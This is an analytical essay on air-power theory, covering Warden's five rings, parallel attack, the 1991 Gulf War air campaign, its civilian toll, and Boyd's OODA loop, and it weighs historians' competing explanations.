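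Historians still argue about why Japan surrendered. The United States destroyed Hiroshima with an atomic bomb on 6 August. On 9 August the Soviet Union invaded Manchuria and a second bomb destroyed Nagasaki, and the emperor decided to surrender that night. The United States Strategic Bombing Survey's *Summary Report (Pacific War)* (1946) made the counterfactual judgment that Japan would have surrendered before the end of 1945 even without the atomic bombs, the Soviet attack or any plan for an invasion. Pape attributes the surrender to the blockade and the Soviet attack, which he argues convinced Japan's leaders that they could not defend the home islands. Others attribute it to the atomic bombs. The emperor's statements support both views, since he mentioned the new bomb to the public and the Soviet attack to his troops.

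On any of these accounts, Japan was not paralyzed in the strict sense. It still had millions of soldiers, and its government could still decide to stop fighting and make nearly all of them obey.

### Re-attack and its price

The Survey concluded that no single attack permanently put an indispensable industry out of action. At Leuna, repair crews needed between two and ten days to restart production and about five weeks to get most of it back. The bombers had to return every week or two to keep production near zero, both there and at every other plant on the list.

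They could do this only after the German fighter force had lost control of the air. Long-range American fighters reached Europe in numbers in early 1944, with orders to seek out German fighters instead of just guarding the bombers. Harrison and Voth cite an estimate that 30 percent of German fighter pilots died each month in 1944. The theorists had wanted to paralyze the enemy instead of wearing down its forces, but the Allies had to wear down the German air force first. The Survey acknowledged that Allied troops overran the German armies before the full effects of the economic collapse reached the front.

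The Survey estimates that bombing killed at least 305,000 people in Germany and wounded at least 780,000. It estimates that about 330,000 people died in Japan, including those killed by the atomic bombs. The Americans and British lost nearly 160,000 airmen in the European air war. Whole cities received 31 percent of the bombs that Allied heavy bombers dropped on Germany, more than any other kind of target, but these raids did little to reduce war production. Raids on factories and rail yards also killed civilians, since only about a fifth of the bombs that American crews aimed at precision targets landed within 1,000 feet of them. Harrison thinks the bombing shortened the war, but that the Allies could have shortened it by as much with fewer deaths.

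## The enemy as a system: the five rings model

In 1943, Allied bombers attacked one industry at a time, and most of their bombs missed. John Warden, the colonel behind the first plan for the 1991 air war against Iraq, thought accurate weapons had removed both limits. An air force could now hit targets of every kind across a whole country in one night, if it knew which to choose.

Warden's answer was the five rings model, which he published in 1995 as "The Enemy as a System". He covered much of the same material in a chapter of *Battlefield of the Future*, edited by Schneider and Grinter. In Gautam's *Interview with John Warden*, Warden recalls that he first developed the rings to explain what air power did for a nation, and they later became a targeting tool.

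### The rings

Warden claims that every organization of living things has the same five parts, or rings, though the details vary. Leadership directs the system and includes the communications and security that leaders rely on. System essentials are what the system cannot run without, especially its sources of energy. Infrastructure ties the system together, the population makes it work, and fielded forces protect it.

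| Ring | State | Electric company | Drug cartel | Human body |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Leadership | Government, communications, security | Central control | Leader, communications, security | Brain, eyes, nerves |
| System essentials | Electricity, oil, food, money | Heat or water power coming in, electricity going out | Coca and the means to process it | Food, oxygen, vital organs |
| Infrastructure | Roads, airfields, factories | Transmission lines | Roads, air routes, sea lanes | Blood vessels, bones, muscles |
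| Population | People | Workers | Growers, processors, distributors | Cells |
| Fielded forces | Military, police, firefighters | Repair crews | Street soldiers | White blood cells |

Warden puts leadership at the center because only the leaders can agree to what the attacker wants. He compares the army to a shield. He thinks fighting the army may help the attacker reach the real goal, but it can also be "a total waste of time and energy."

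Warden's main example is a drug lord in a mountain retreat. An enemy threatens to empty his bank accounts, cut his communications, destroy his cocaine plant and flatten his house unless he stops selling in one country. Warden expects any remotely rational leader to agree. If the drug lord refuses, the enemy can instead cut him off from his suppliers and pushers. They hear nothing from headquarters, run low on money and stock, and soon look for another cartel or another line of work. The cartel can no longer sell drugs, although almost everyone in it is unharmed.

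This example illustrates paralysis well, but it also shows a weakness. The pushers who join another cartel may sell the same drug on the same corners. Paralyzing one organization doesn't help much if its members can quickly resume the same work elsewhere.

Warden puts an electric company's repair crews in the outermost ring, the one he most wants to bypass. An attacker who wrecks the control room but leaves the crews alone has spared the people who will get the power back on. A state's outer ring likewise includes firefighters and soldiers who can clear roads and restore telephone lines.

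Each ring also contains five rings of its own. A planner can study a country's electricity as a separate system, with its own leadership, essentials and other rings, and then do the same for any part of it. Warden applies this to General George Patton's Third Army, which advanced quickly across France in 1944. Patton could not have directed a fast offensive if the Germans had cut off his information, and he would have had to slow down if they had cut off his fuel. In either case, most of his soldiers and tanks would have survived. Fadok says Warden expected this repeated division to reveal the centers of gravity whose loss would wholly or partly paralyze a system.

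### Physical and morale effects

In "The Enemy as a System," Warden treats an enemy's fighting performance as its physical strength multiplied by its morale, so if either is close to zero, performance is too. An army that has perfect morale, scored at 1, but has lost nine-tenths of its physical strength performs at a tenth of its old level.

Warden preferred physical targets because an attacker can, in principle, find out everything about them, but nobody can reliably predict morale. In the *Battlefield of the Future* chapter, he also admits that organizations respond to the same pressure in countless ways, so an attacker can't calculate exactly what pressure will make an enemy give in. If the enemy won't give in, he falls back on paralysis.

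The equation is only a metaphor, since neither quantity has a unit. It also treats the two quantities as independent, although determined people repair things faster. The hundreds of thousands of workers who kept rebuilding Germany's fuel plants in 1944 were restoring its physical strength.

### Parallel attack

Warden advises striking "very fast." In a parallel attack, the attacker strikes many kinds of target at once instead of one after another. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Firing for Effects* explains the name by comparing the attack to an electric circuit in which one switch lights every bulb at the same time. Earlier air campaigns usually worked through the enemy's radar sites, airfields and missile batteries before reaching the targets planners most wanted to hit.

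Warden estimates that a state has a few hundred vital targets, each with about ten aimpoints (spots that one weapon has to hit). Hitting 300 such targets would therefore take about 3,000 accurate weapons. He thinks most of these targets are small and expensive, have few backups and are hard to repair.

To see why speed matters, suppose a country has 100 vital targets and an attacker disables five a day. If each takes ten days to repair, the number out of action climbs to 50 and stays there, because by then the country is also restoring five a day. If repairs take four days, the number levels off at 20. In general, it levels off at the number disabled per day multiplied by the days each repair takes, up to the total number of targets. A country that can function with half its targets working would survive either campaign.

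A single blow that disables all 100 targets would stop that country at once. But if every target has its own repair crew and repairs take four days, everything would be working again on the fourth day.

Warden's case for parallel attack depends on the defender having too few repair crews. He sometimes asked audiences to imagine 150 tornadoes striking the United States simultaneously, so that no town could spare help for another. Suppose a country has 100 targets, each repair takes four days, and crews can work on only 20 sites at a time. If the attacker disables five targets a day, the crews can just keep up. If the attacker disables all 100 at once, the crews restore only 20 every four days. The country doesn't have half its targets back until day 12, instead of day four with enough crews, so the shortage triples the length of the paralysis.

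Without further strikes, the country recovers by day 20. The attacker could prolong the paralysis by striking five restored targets a day, which would keep at least 80 out of action indefinitely. Without the initial parallel attack, the same five strikes a day would never have disabled more than 20. This is the best argument for parallel attack, but it assumes the attacker can see which targets are working again and can still reach them.

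### Whether the rings are a ranked list

Warden has complained that readers often mistake the rings for a list of targets in which the inner ones matter more, according to a US Air Force summary of *Airpower Reborn* (2015), edited by John Andreas Olsen. He wanted planners to decide what future they were after, work backwards to the changes it required, and use the rings to see how the parts of the enemy affected each other.

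His own writing partly supports him. In his *Battlefield of the Future* chapter, he writes that the most important centers of gravity depend on the effect the attacker wants. But he also tells planners to work from the inside out, and says that leadership is always the most lucrative place to cause paralysis. The US Army War College's War Room podcast summarizes the theory as saying that attacks closer to the center have greater effects, which is an understandable reading.

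### Objections and replies

Richard Szafranski, another Air Force colonel, answers Warden in the next chapter of Schneider and Grinter's book. He thinks the theory is useful against weak industrial states but underestimates how much an enemy can change. A man can't grow a second brain during a fight, but a government can move its work from one large computer to hundreds of laptops, or replace a five-meter satellite dish with thousands of half-meter ones. It can also shut down its own power grid, so that the attacker can't tell which power stations the bombs have disabled.

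Warden expects the enemy to adapt. He says a cartel that loses its finances will "search furiously" for a replacement, and he relies on parallel attack to leave it no time to find one. That is a reasonable answer for repairs made during a war, but it doesn't cover changes made beforehand. A country that has already spread its communications over thousands of small dishes no longer has a few hundred vital targets, so the dependence condition fails before the attack begins.

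Enemies also differ more than the table of rings suggests. According to *The Five-Ring Circus* (Pietrucha, 2015), an American division of 15,000 men in the Korean War needed 500 tons of supplies a day, while a Chinese division of 10,000 needed only 60, less than a fifth as much per soldier. Supply was a system essential for both armies, but the same damage to roads and railways would have hurt the Americans far more.

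Pietrucha also rejects the idea of a single brain. He argues that even dictatorships have to spread control widely to function. By 2015 the United States had hunted the leaders of insurgent and terrorist groups for almost fifteen years, and he says that not one group had collapsed in the way the theory predicts. Warden could reply that his leadership ring includes communications as well as people, and that an attacker who can't find the leader should go after system essentials instead. That reply preserves the model but gives up its boldest claim, that attacking the center brings a quick victory.

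Another complaint is that the rings leave out politics. Szafranski points out that a paralyzed enemy hasn't necessarily surrendered, and that a leader who has lost his communications may not know how badly he is losing. Warden largely concedes this. He thinks Saddam Hussein, Iraq's ruler, took weeks to understand what the bombing was doing to him, and that attackers may have to send the enemy accurate reports of its own losses. The American planners intended to do that in 1991 but never managed it.

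Warden wants the enemy leader cut off from information so that he can't act, but also well informed so that he will give in, and an attacker can't fully achieve both at once.

The attacker also has to know what to hit. Warden says dividing the rings reduces this problem, because planners can see what they don't know and look only for that. This helps up to a point, but five rings become 25 after one division and 125 after two, and a mistake about which branch matters could send the bombers to the wrong place. Some facilities are also ambiguous, and Szafranski notes that the same fermentation tanks can make beer or biological weapons. An enemy that hides its command posts under schools and hospitals forces the attacker either to leave them alone or to kill civilians, and killing civilians is a poor fit for a strategy meant to spare people.

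Wilhelm (1995), in *The USAF and Technological Asymmetry*, argues that American air-power theory depends on certainty about how the enemy will react and on technology that removes the confusion of war. She thinks the Air Force had not examined these assumptions carefully. In her view, a method that worked once may fail the next time because the enemy has learned from its success. Plans for parallel attack are especially vulnerable to this because planners choose most of the targets in advance.

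Szafranski doubts that parallel attack is really parallel, since aircraft have to deal with air defenses before they can safely attack anything else. Barry Schneider, one of the book's editors, suggested to him that strikes in quick succession may have the same effect as simultaneous ones if the enemy has no time to respond. Schneider is right, because in the example of the 100 targets, a six-hour gap between the first and last strikes hardly matters if repairs take four days.

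The enemy's size is a bigger difficulty. Szafranski observes that the American nuclear war plan had long aimed to hit Soviet leaders, industry and armed forces together, and that staying ready to carry it out cost trillions of dollars over several decades. He expects a non-nuclear version to need comparable spending against a large country such as China. Warden estimates that each state has a few hundred vital targets, which makes the reach condition look much easier to meet, but he gives no count for a country as large as China.

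### China's system destruction warfare

The Chinese military has a related idea called system destruction warfare. Jeffrey Engstrom's *Systems Confrontation and System Destruction Warfare* (2018), a study for the RAND Corporation, describes how Chinese military writers see modern war as a contest between two "operational systems," each combining command, reconnaissance, firepower, information warfare and support. They recommend attacking the flow of information within the enemy's system, its most important components, the structure that connects them, and the timing of its operations. Like Warden, they hope to make an enemy's forces useless without destroying most of them. But they concentrate on the military's own sensors, data links and command posts, whereas Warden's rings cover a whole society. That makes their aim closer to what Pape calls military decapitation, and less dependent on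 a government's willingness to give in. They drew heavily on American campaigns, above all the 1991 war against Iraq, but China has not fought a major war since 1979, so the idea remains untested in combat.

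## Whether the 1991 air campaign paralyzed Iraq

Iraq invaded Kuwait in August 1990. In January 1991, a US-led Coalition began bombing Iraq to force it out. The war lasted 43 days and ended in a lopsided Coalition victory. By the end, much of the Iraqi army in Kuwait could not move or fight effectively. But Saddam Hussein's government kept sending orders throughout the war, and it stayed in power for another twelve years.

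The main source on the bombing is the Gulf War Air Power Survey's *Operations and Effects and Effectiveness* (1993). The US Air Force commissioned it, and Eliot Cohen, a political scientist, directed it. Cohen's staff modeled it on the Strategic Bombing Survey of the 1940s, whose investigators could read German files and question German ministers. Cohen's staff had no access to Iraqi records, so their work is much stronger on what the Coalition hit than on how the bombing changed Iraqi decisions.

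### From Instant Thunder to Desert Storm

John Warden and his staff at the Pentagon wrote the first plan, Instant Thunder, in August 1990. They chose the name as a criticism of Rolling Thunder, the gradual bombing of North Vietnam in the 1960s. Instant Thunder listed 84 targets, nearly all in the inner rings of Warden's five-ring model. It left out the Iraqi army in Kuwait, including the Republican Guard, the elite divisions that helped keep Saddam in power.

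Warden briefed General Norman Schwarzkopf, who would command the war, and General Colin Powell, the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff. HistoryNet's *The Air Campaign*, a short review of Warden's book, says both were "wowed." But Powell also wanted the Iraqi army destroyed, and said he wanted to leave "smoking tanks as kilometer posts all the way to Baghdad."

A September version of the plan still said that bombing strategic targets would end the government's control of Iraq and cause internal strife and a change of regime. Schwarzkopf doubted that it would achieve all this, but he approved it when he had few ground troops and therefore few alternatives. As more troops arrived that autumn, his staff made Warden's idea the first of four phases in what became Operation Desert Storm. The second phase was to win control of the air over Kuwait, the third to bomb the Iraqi army there, and the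 fourth to attack on the ground.

The Coalition had so many aircraft that it could start the first three phases at almost the same time. GAO's *Operation Desert Storm Air War* counts about 40,000 flights to attack ground targets and 50,000 support flights. The United States dropped an average of 85 percent as much bomb tonnage per day as it had on Germany and Japan in World War II.

More than half of the Coalition's air attacks were on Iraqi forces in and around Kuwait. About 15 percent of strikes on surface targets were against what the planners considered the core of Iraq's power: leadership, communications, electricity, oil, transport, military industry, Scud missiles, and nuclear, biological and chemical weapons. The strikes on leadership and communications, which tested Warden's theory most directly, numbered nearly 850, or roughly 2 percent of the total.

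### Leadership and communications

The planners saw Saddam's government as a nervous system and hoped that bombing his palaces, ministries, command bunkers and telephone exchanges would stop him from directing the war. On the first two nights they relied on cruise missiles and the F-117, an aircraft that radar could hardly detect, because these could reach Baghdad before the Coalition had suppressed its air defenses.

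Killing Saddam would have been the simplest way to remove him, but President George Bush did not want to make that an open aim. It would also have been hard, because Saddam seldom slept in one place for more than a few nights. American officials remembered their trouble finding Manuel Noriega, the ruler of Panama, even after the United States invaded his country in 1989. On the first night, the planners targeted only the places where Saddam was more likely to be, usually with one precision bomb or missile each. In the sixth week, they were still sending aircraft after bunkers and converted motor homes he might have been using.

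Communications looked like an easier target because Western companies had built much of the telephone system and the planners knew its layout. F-117s hit the most important exchange in Baghdad twice in the first five days. They destroyed its microwave tower and part of the top two floors, which held the switching equipment.

By the end of the second week, the national communications system had still not collapsed. Calls could travel by buried cable, microwave or fiber-optic line, and computerized switches could reroute them when one path failed. The planners kept looking for the link whose loss would cut Baghdad off from the army. They bombed relay stations along an oil pipeline and then two bridges in central Baghdad that they thought carried fiber-optic cables. The cable at the relay stations ran underground and usually survived the destruction of the buildings unless a bomb hit its junction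 box.

The growth of the target lists shows how much the planners were still learning:

| Type of target | Known on 15 January | Known on 26 February |
|---|---|---|
| Leadership | 33 | 44 |
| Communications | 56 | 146 |
| Electricity | 17 | 29 |
| Railroads and bridges | 33 | 89 |
| All types on the master list | 481 | 772 |

The list of communications targets nearly tripled, largely because bombing the exchanges had not produced the result the planners expected. Iraq's ability to send orders did not depend on a few dozen buildings. A longer list does not by itself prove that the planning was poor, because combat creates new targets and an enemy hides some of what it has.

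Iraq's nuclear program was even harder to find. After Israel bombed an Iraqi reactor in 1981, Iraq responded by developing several ways to enrich uranium and scattering the work among hidden sites. The main target list had two nuclear sites when the war began, but inspectors found more than twenty after the war.

Just before the ground offensive, American intelligence judged that about 45 leadership and communications targets were still working. The Gulf War Air Power Survey concluded that the bombing had disrupted the regime but had neither paralyzed nor broken it. It argued that disruption was a fairer standard than paralysis, because by the stricter standard two supposedly vital sets of attacks had failed completely in a very successful war. That standard is generous to the planners, whose September briefing had promised to eliminate the government's control. The stricter standard also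 matters more for a theory of paralysis, because a government that is only disrupted can still resist.

Complete success might also have hurt the Coalition, which was listening to Iraqi signals and would have lost a source of intelligence if every line had been cut. Partial damage could have helped the Coalition if it had forced the Iraqis onto radios, which are easier to intercept. But Iraqi commanders had strict rules against using radios, and in Kuwait they largely followed those rules until the ground war.

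### Air defenses, electricity and oil

Iraq's air defenses came much closer to paralysis. The Coalition jammed their radars, fired missiles that homed in on radar signals, and sent drones that looked like attacking aircraft. Within days, Iraq could no longer coordinate the defense of its airspace. Most of its air force stayed on the ground, and from late January many of its planes fled to Iran. Iraqi gunners kept shooting at aircraft overhead, but the Coalition could fly almost anywhere for six weeks with few losses.

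An air defense network is unusually easy to paralyze. It has to find a fast aircraft and pass on its position within minutes, so even a short interruption can make it useless. But an army in trenches can wait a day for a courier. The same damage to communications can therefore paralyze one part of a country's forces and barely affect another.

Electricity failed almost as quickly. Iraq had about 25 major power plants on its national grid, and the Coalition hit 11 of them in the first two days. Most of central and southern Iraq was dark by the second night. The plant at Nasiriyah could still produce power, but its manager shut it down on 19 January to protect the equipment. By the end of the war, the attacks had destroyed, damaged or cut off almost 88 percent of the country's generating capacity, and the small plants that remained could probably supply only their own neighborhoods.

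The planners hoped the blackout would hamper Iraqi commanders and turn the public against Saddam. The investigators found no hard evidence of either effect. Backup generators kept the most important military systems running, as the planners had known they would. The blackout may still have made communications less reliable, but nobody has been able to measure by how much.

The attacks on oil had even less effect on the war, although they disabled more than 90 percent of Iraq's refining capacity. Iraq's army barely moved and had enough diesel for weeks or months of combat, and the ground war lasted only 100 hours. The lost capacity might have mattered in a longer war. Germany's army ran out of fuel in 1945 after months of heavy fighting.

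### Orders, maps and missiles

The clearest sign that Iraqi command still worked came on 29 January, after twelve days of bombing, when Iraqi troops attacked into Saudi Arabia and captured the town of Khafji. *Um Al-Ma'arik (The Mother of All Battles)* (Woods 2008), a study based on captured Iraqi records, describes this as a raid by several divisions. A paralyzed high command could not have organized it. Saddam had met the commanders in Basra two days earlier, so he did not need a telephone to give them their instructions. Coalition aircraft badly damaged the attacking force, and Saudi and Qatari troops retook the town by 31 January. Although Khafji was a defeat, the Iraqi war college later taught it as a model operation.

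Iraqi commanders were much worse at seeing what the enemy was doing. While Iraq watched the coast and the Kuwaiti border, the Coalition moved two army corps far to the west, where they could go around the Iraqi defenses. Woods reproduces a map from a secret Iraqi history written in 1994. It shows the situation on 15 February 1991 but omits the western force. Iraqi officers certainly knew about that force by 1994, so the map probably records what headquarters believed in February 1991, though it could also be a careless drawing.

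Better information might not have saved the Iraqis. Schwarzkopf said afterward that Saddam would have been "incapable of moving out to counter this move, even if he knew." Tanks that left their positions would have been easy targets from the air. Iraq's lack of information and its inability to maneuver both came largely from losing control of the sky.

Iraq also kept firing Scuds, its short-range ballistic missiles, at Saudi Arabia and Israel. The missiles were inaccurate, but each launch showed that a crew could still carry out an order, whether it was new or had been given earlier. Many launchers were mobile, so Coalition aircraft had to search whole areas of desert instead of attacking known sites. The hunt took so many aircraft that it delayed the shift to bombing the Iraqi army. The last launches came on 25 February, the day after the ground offensive began.

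That same day, Saddam apparently managed to send his troops in Kuwait a general order to withdraw. It reached at least some of them, and large parts of the army left. An attacker who had fully cut off the army from its leaders might have faced units that stayed and fought because nobody had told them to leave.

### The army in Kuwait

The planners wanted to destroy half of Iraq's armor and artillery in Kuwait before the ground attack. They expected this to take ten to twelve days overall, and less for the Republican Guard. It took much longer because the weather was unusually bad, pilots dropped many unguided bombs, and nobody could easily tell which tanks were already wrecked. Iraqi losses climbed only after aircraft with guided bombs began targeting individual vehicles.

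Destroying equipment mattered less than frightening the people who used it. Iraqi soldiers learned that tanks attracted bombs, and many stayed away from their tanks. A study after the war found that in a typical encounter, the Iraqi tanks were stationary and silent, and the only Iraqis in sight were surrendering. When helicopters hit the first vehicle in a column, the crews of the others began to run. Bombing also kept the armored divisions from moving to block the Coalition's advance. The Gulf War Air Power Survey calls these divisions "essentially paralyzed or demoralized."

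The investigators estimated that 200,000 to 222,000 Iraqi troops were in the area when the ground war began. The Coalition captured 86,000 of them. Perhaps 100,000 escaped, along with about a third of the tanks and armored personnel carriers Iraq had brought there. The investigators estimated that 14,000 to 34,000 were killed in the ground war, but they combined several rough guesses to get that range, so the true figure could be well outside it.

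The army in Kuwait therefore fits the definition of paralysis quite well, since it still had many men and working weapons but could hardly do anything useful with them. Yet this paralysis came mostly from weeks of bombing the troops themselves, which Warden had hoped to avoid, and the coalition still needed a ground offensive to win. The investigators declined to guess how long the troops would have held out without a ground attack.

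### Explaining the victory

Warden's admirers credit his theory for the air campaign, and HistoryNet calls his book its "intellectual foundation." He clearly influenced the opening nights, and the early collapse of Iraq's air defenses made all later operations easier. But his boldest claim was that an attacker could win without dealing with the enemy's army, and the Coalition dropped most of its bombs on Iraq's army.

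Too little bombing was probably not the main problem, although his supporters could fairly reply that the theory never got a proper test. Leadership and communications received only a small share of the strikes, and the emphasis moved to Kuwait after about ten days. But the Coalition still made 480 precision strikes on fewer than 200 leadership and communications targets. It kept discovering more of them, and planners could not have learned where the remaining cables were by dropping more bombs.

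Pape argued that denial, in this case bombing the army and its supplies, made Saddam willing to leave Kuwait by making it impossible to defend. Iraq did accept a Soviet proposal for withdrawal just before the ground war, though its terms fell short of U.S. demands. Venable and Lukasik call Desert Storm the "gold standard" for Pape's argument and agree that strategic bombing did not decide the war.

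In *Warden Vs Pape* (2000), Major Christopher Bence of the US Air Force wanted to combine the two theories. He argues that Pape's approach alone would have dragged the Coalition into a bloody war of attrition on the ground. This seems unfair to Pape, who wanted aircraft to wear down the army first so that ground troops would have little left to do, which is roughly what happened. Bence also says, in a single sentence, that the bombing paralyzed Iraq's leaders and that their forces showed no sign of retreating. If the leaders were paralyzed, that did little to free Kuwait.

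Stephen Biddle, another political scientist, thought both sides gave air power too much credit. In "Victory Misunderstood" (1996), he pointed out that thousands of Iraqi armored vehicles survived the bombing and that some Republican Guard units stood and fought. Those units still lost almost everything and did very little damage. He argued that advanced weapons had let the attackers exploit the mistakes of badly trained Iraqi troops. For example, Iraqi crews piled sand around their tanks instead of digging them into the ground. The sand did not stop American shells, and it showed gunners where to aim. Computer simulations of one battle suggested that American losses would have risen sharply if the Iraqis had avoided such mistakes or the Americans had lacked their best equipment.

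Of the three explanations, Pape's best accounts for why so many Iraqis gave up and why their armor stayed put. Biddle's better accounts for the units that resisted, since the bombing had not paralyzed crews that were still shooting. Neither explanation requires that Saddam lost control of his government. If Biddle is right, the same bombing would have achieved much less against a skilled army that could hide its vehicles and act without waiting for orders.

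American planners nonetheless drew on Warden's ideas in later wars. Davis, in *The USAF in the Persian Gulf War*, traces how the strategic bombing of Iraq became the template for campaigns in Bosnia, Serbia and Afghanistan. Cohen was more cautious, judging it "probably too soon" to announce a new era of warfare (quoted in Bloomgarden and Conetta 1994).

The Iraqis also studied the war, and because their command had survived, they could use what they learned to prepare for another attack. By November 1991, the Iraqi Air Force had compiled *The Role of the Air Force and Air Defense* (1991), a top-secret dossier with recommendations on electronic warfare.

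### The Al Firdos bunker

Early on 13 February, two F-117s each dropped a 2,000-pound bomb on the Al Firdos bunker in a Baghdad suburb. The planners had ignored it and nine similar bunkers for weeks because nobody seemed to be using them, but American intelligence had since reported signs that this one had become a command post. The planners did not know that families were sleeping on its upper floor. Iraqi sources at first reported 200 to 300 civilian deaths, including more than 100 children, and a widely cited later count is 408.

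Television showed the bodies that morning. Schwarzkopf began personally reviewing every target in central Baghdad, and strikes on leadership targets dropped sharply for about a week. Intelligence officers suggested cutting three more Baghdad bridges to sever the cables they carried, but the planners could not act on the suggestion. Attacks on the leadership picked up again only in the last week of the war.

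The pause probably did not save Saddam's government, which had already survived four weeks of bombing. But it shows that an attacker can be forced to stop striking targets that its weapons can easily reach. Both bombs hit where the pilots aimed them, but the attackers were wrong about who was inside.

### Deaths after the bombing stopped

Coalition planners tried to spare civilians, and by the standards of earlier bombing they largely succeeded. Greenpeace estimated that bombs killed 2,278 Iraqi civilians. William Arkin, who inspected many of the damaged sites for Greenpeace, found no evidence of indiscriminate attacks on cities.

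Arkin also estimated that 70,000 to 90,000 more civilians than normal died between April and December 1991. This is thirty to forty times the number killed by bombs. He attributed the deaths mainly to the loss of electricity, which had powered water purification and sewage treatment. Baghdad lost its running water within three days of the first attack. By May, a Harvard team was reporting much more cholera, typhoid and gastroenteritis, as well as malnutrition among children. A separate estimate put deaths from the war's indirect effects on health at 111,000.

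These figures come from comparing a household survey with normal death rates, so they depend on how well families remembered and on what counts as normal. They also can't separate the effects of the bombing from those of other events in Iraq that year, including trade sanctions, a civil war and the flight of hundreds of thousands of refugees. The Gulf War Air Power Survey puts much of the blame on Saddam, who refused the United Nations' conditions for selling oil to buy food and medicine, and who repaired Baghdad before the rest of the country.

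The planners meant the power cuts to be temporary, so their policy was to hit switches and transformers, which are quicker to replace, and to leave the generators alone. But the written instructions did not reach all the squadrons until early February, by which time most of the damage had been done. Crews had often bombed the generator halls because these were bigger targets. The planners also assumed that Saddam would soon fall and that the Coalition would then help his successor restore the power. Iraqi engineers restored it without that help, and by mid-1992 Baghdad's main plant was back to 90 percent of its old capacity.

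Even if the true number of postwar deaths was a quarter of Arkin's lower estimate, it would be several times the number killed by bombs. "You can't separate neat and clean bombing from postwar deaths," Arkin said. The power cuts had little visible effect on the army, which had generators, and their worst effects on civilians came after the army had lost.

### The uprisings of 1991

Bush declared a ceasefire on 28 February. Within days, Shiite Muslims in the south and Kurds in the north rose against the government, and for a few weeks the rebels held most of Iraq's provinces. This was the internal strife promised in the September plan. Western reporters met ordinary Iraqis who criticized Saddam openly for the first time in years.

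But the uprisings began after a humiliating defeat on the ground, as soldiers streamed home from Kuwait, so they can't be attributed to the bombing of Baghdad alone. The rebels were also poorly organized and had few heavy weapons. Saddam still had the divisions that had escaped from Kuwait, other troops who had never been there, and a working chain of command to direct them. At the ceasefire talks, Schwarzkopf had agreed to let Iraq fly helicopters, which its commanders then used against the rebels.

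Coalition troops were occupying part of southern Iraq at the time but did not intervene. They had come to free Kuwait, and removing Saddam was not one of their official aims. His forces crushed both uprisings by early April and killed tens of thousands of people. He remained in power until an American-led ground invasion overthrew him in 2003.

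## Decision speed: the OODA loop

In February 1991, Saddam Hussein's headquarters could still send orders, but it apparently did not know that two Coalition army corps had moved far to the west of Kuwait. John Boyd thought an attacker could put an enemy in this position deliberately. If the attacker keeps changing the situation faster than the enemy can understand it, the enemy's orders will be wrong by the time they arrive, even if its communications still work.

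Boyd flew fighters in the Korean War, retired from the US Air Force in 1975, and spent much of his retirement giving briefings on why people win and lose conflicts. He published almost nothing, so the main written source is *A Discourse on Winning and Losing* (Boyd, 2018), a posthumous collection of his slides. The slides are terse because Boyd meant to explain them in talks that could last for hours.

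### The four steps

The OODA loop is Boyd's cycle of observing, orienting, deciding and acting. For example, an officer observes dust rising from a road, orients by interpreting it as a column of tanks, decides to block the road with antitank guns, and acts by sending them. What he sees next starts another cycle.

Boyd thought orientation mattered most because it shapes the other three steps. In his briefing "Organic Design for Command and Control," he traced a person's orientation to genetic heritage, culture, past experience and unfolding events. One officer might see a dust cloud and think tanks are coming, while another who has fought in a desert might know that this kind of dust comes from trucks. If the first officer is wrong, deciding faster only means he sends his guns to the wrong road sooner.

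Boyd did not sketch the whole loop until the 1990s, for a short briefing called "The Essence of Winning and Losing." In the sketch, arrows run back from the later steps to the earlier ones, and people keep reorienting while they decide and act. They can also act without a separate decision, which *Looped back in*, a defense of Boyd in Armed Forces Journal, compares to a reflex.

### Getting inside an opponent's loop

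In his briefing "Patterns of Conflict," Boyd advised working at a faster tempo than the enemy or, better still, getting inside the enemy's loop. Getting inside the loop means changing the situation before the enemy has finished responding to it.

Suppose two small forces face each other across a river with several crossings. The attackers complete an OODA cycle in two hours, and the defenders need six. At 6 a.m. the defenders see boats at the northern crossing and begin to respond. The attackers move the boats to the middle crossing at 8 and the southern crossing at 10, then land somewhere else at noon. The defenders' troops reach the northern crossing at noon, four hours after the boats left. The attackers have changed the situation three times since the defenders last assessed it. If the defenders start again from what they see at noon, their next move will also be three changes behind.

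The defenders are only late so far, but Boyd expected their position to get worse. Their commander sees his orders keep failing and begins to doubt his reports, so he asks for more checks before he decides. His cycle grows from six hours to eight, which puts him four changes behind instead of three. Fadok describes the loop lengthening in this way until it becomes "a death trap." Boyd thought the confusion would turn into panic, and the enemy would then lose both the ability and the will to resist.

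All this assumes the defenders have to respond to each change. If they kept a reserve within an hour's march of every crossing, they could ignore the boats until somebody landed.

Fadok describes two ways to gain the advantage. One is to tighten your own loop. Boyd favored doing this through mission command, in which subordinates are given an aim and the authority to pursue it without further orders. The other is to loosen the enemy's loop by mixing real threats with bluffs, so the enemy has to work out which is which.

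### How Boyd differs from Warden

Fadok calls John Warden's theory of physical paralysis form-oriented because it concerns the parts that make up an enemy. He calls Boyd's theory of psychological paralysis process-oriented because it concerns how the enemy makes sense of events.

Suppose a headquarters directs ten brigades. A planner who followed Warden would bomb its telephone exchange to stop its orders from getting out. A planner who followed Boyd might spare the exchange and use feints to mislead the headquarters, because working telephones would carry its mistaken orders to all ten brigades. The two methods can conflict, since feints cannot mislead a headquarters that receives no reports. But Fadok thinks they complement each other, and a sudden attack on many targets at once would also give commanders more than they could make sense of.

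In Fadok's terms, Warden offers a "target set" and Boyd a "mind-set." Boyd refused to write a recipe for victory because a commander who follows one becomes predictable. His reason is sensible, but the lack of a recipe makes his theory harder to test. Testing is also harder because outsiders can't easily tell whether a commander is confused.

### The dispute over Korea

Boyd's best-known evidence came from Korea, where American F-86 Sabres fought Soviet-built MiG-15s. The US Air Force believed its Sabres had shot down about ten MiGs for each Sabre lost, although the MiG could fly higher and climb faster. Boyd used the loop to explain this ratio. The Sabre's bubble canopy gave the pilot a better view, and its hydraulic controls let him switch quickly from one maneuver to another. He could therefore start a new maneuver before the MiG pilot had reacted to the last one.

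The Australian military historian Stephen Robinson, in *The Korean War and the OODA Loop*, argues that the kill ratio to be explained was much lower than ten to one. He had accepted the ten-to-one figure in his 2021 book attacking Boyd, but later corrected himself. Among the historians he cites, Kenneth Werrell puts the ratio at 8.2 to one, Douglas Dildy and Warren Thompson at about 5.8, and Thomas McKelvey Cleaver at somewhere between 1.1 and 1.5. Cleaver says that the Air Force accepted weak evidence of kills and did not count a Sabre as a combat loss if it got home, even if it never flew again.

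The breakdown by Dildy and Thompson is the strongest evidence against Boyd's explanation. They estimate that Sabres shot down about nine MiGs for each loss against most opponents, but only 1.4 against two elite Soviet divisions. Later Sabres had better controls, which may account for some of the difference. But the Sabre's canopy gave much the same view against either group, so most of the difference probably came from the MiG pilots' skill.

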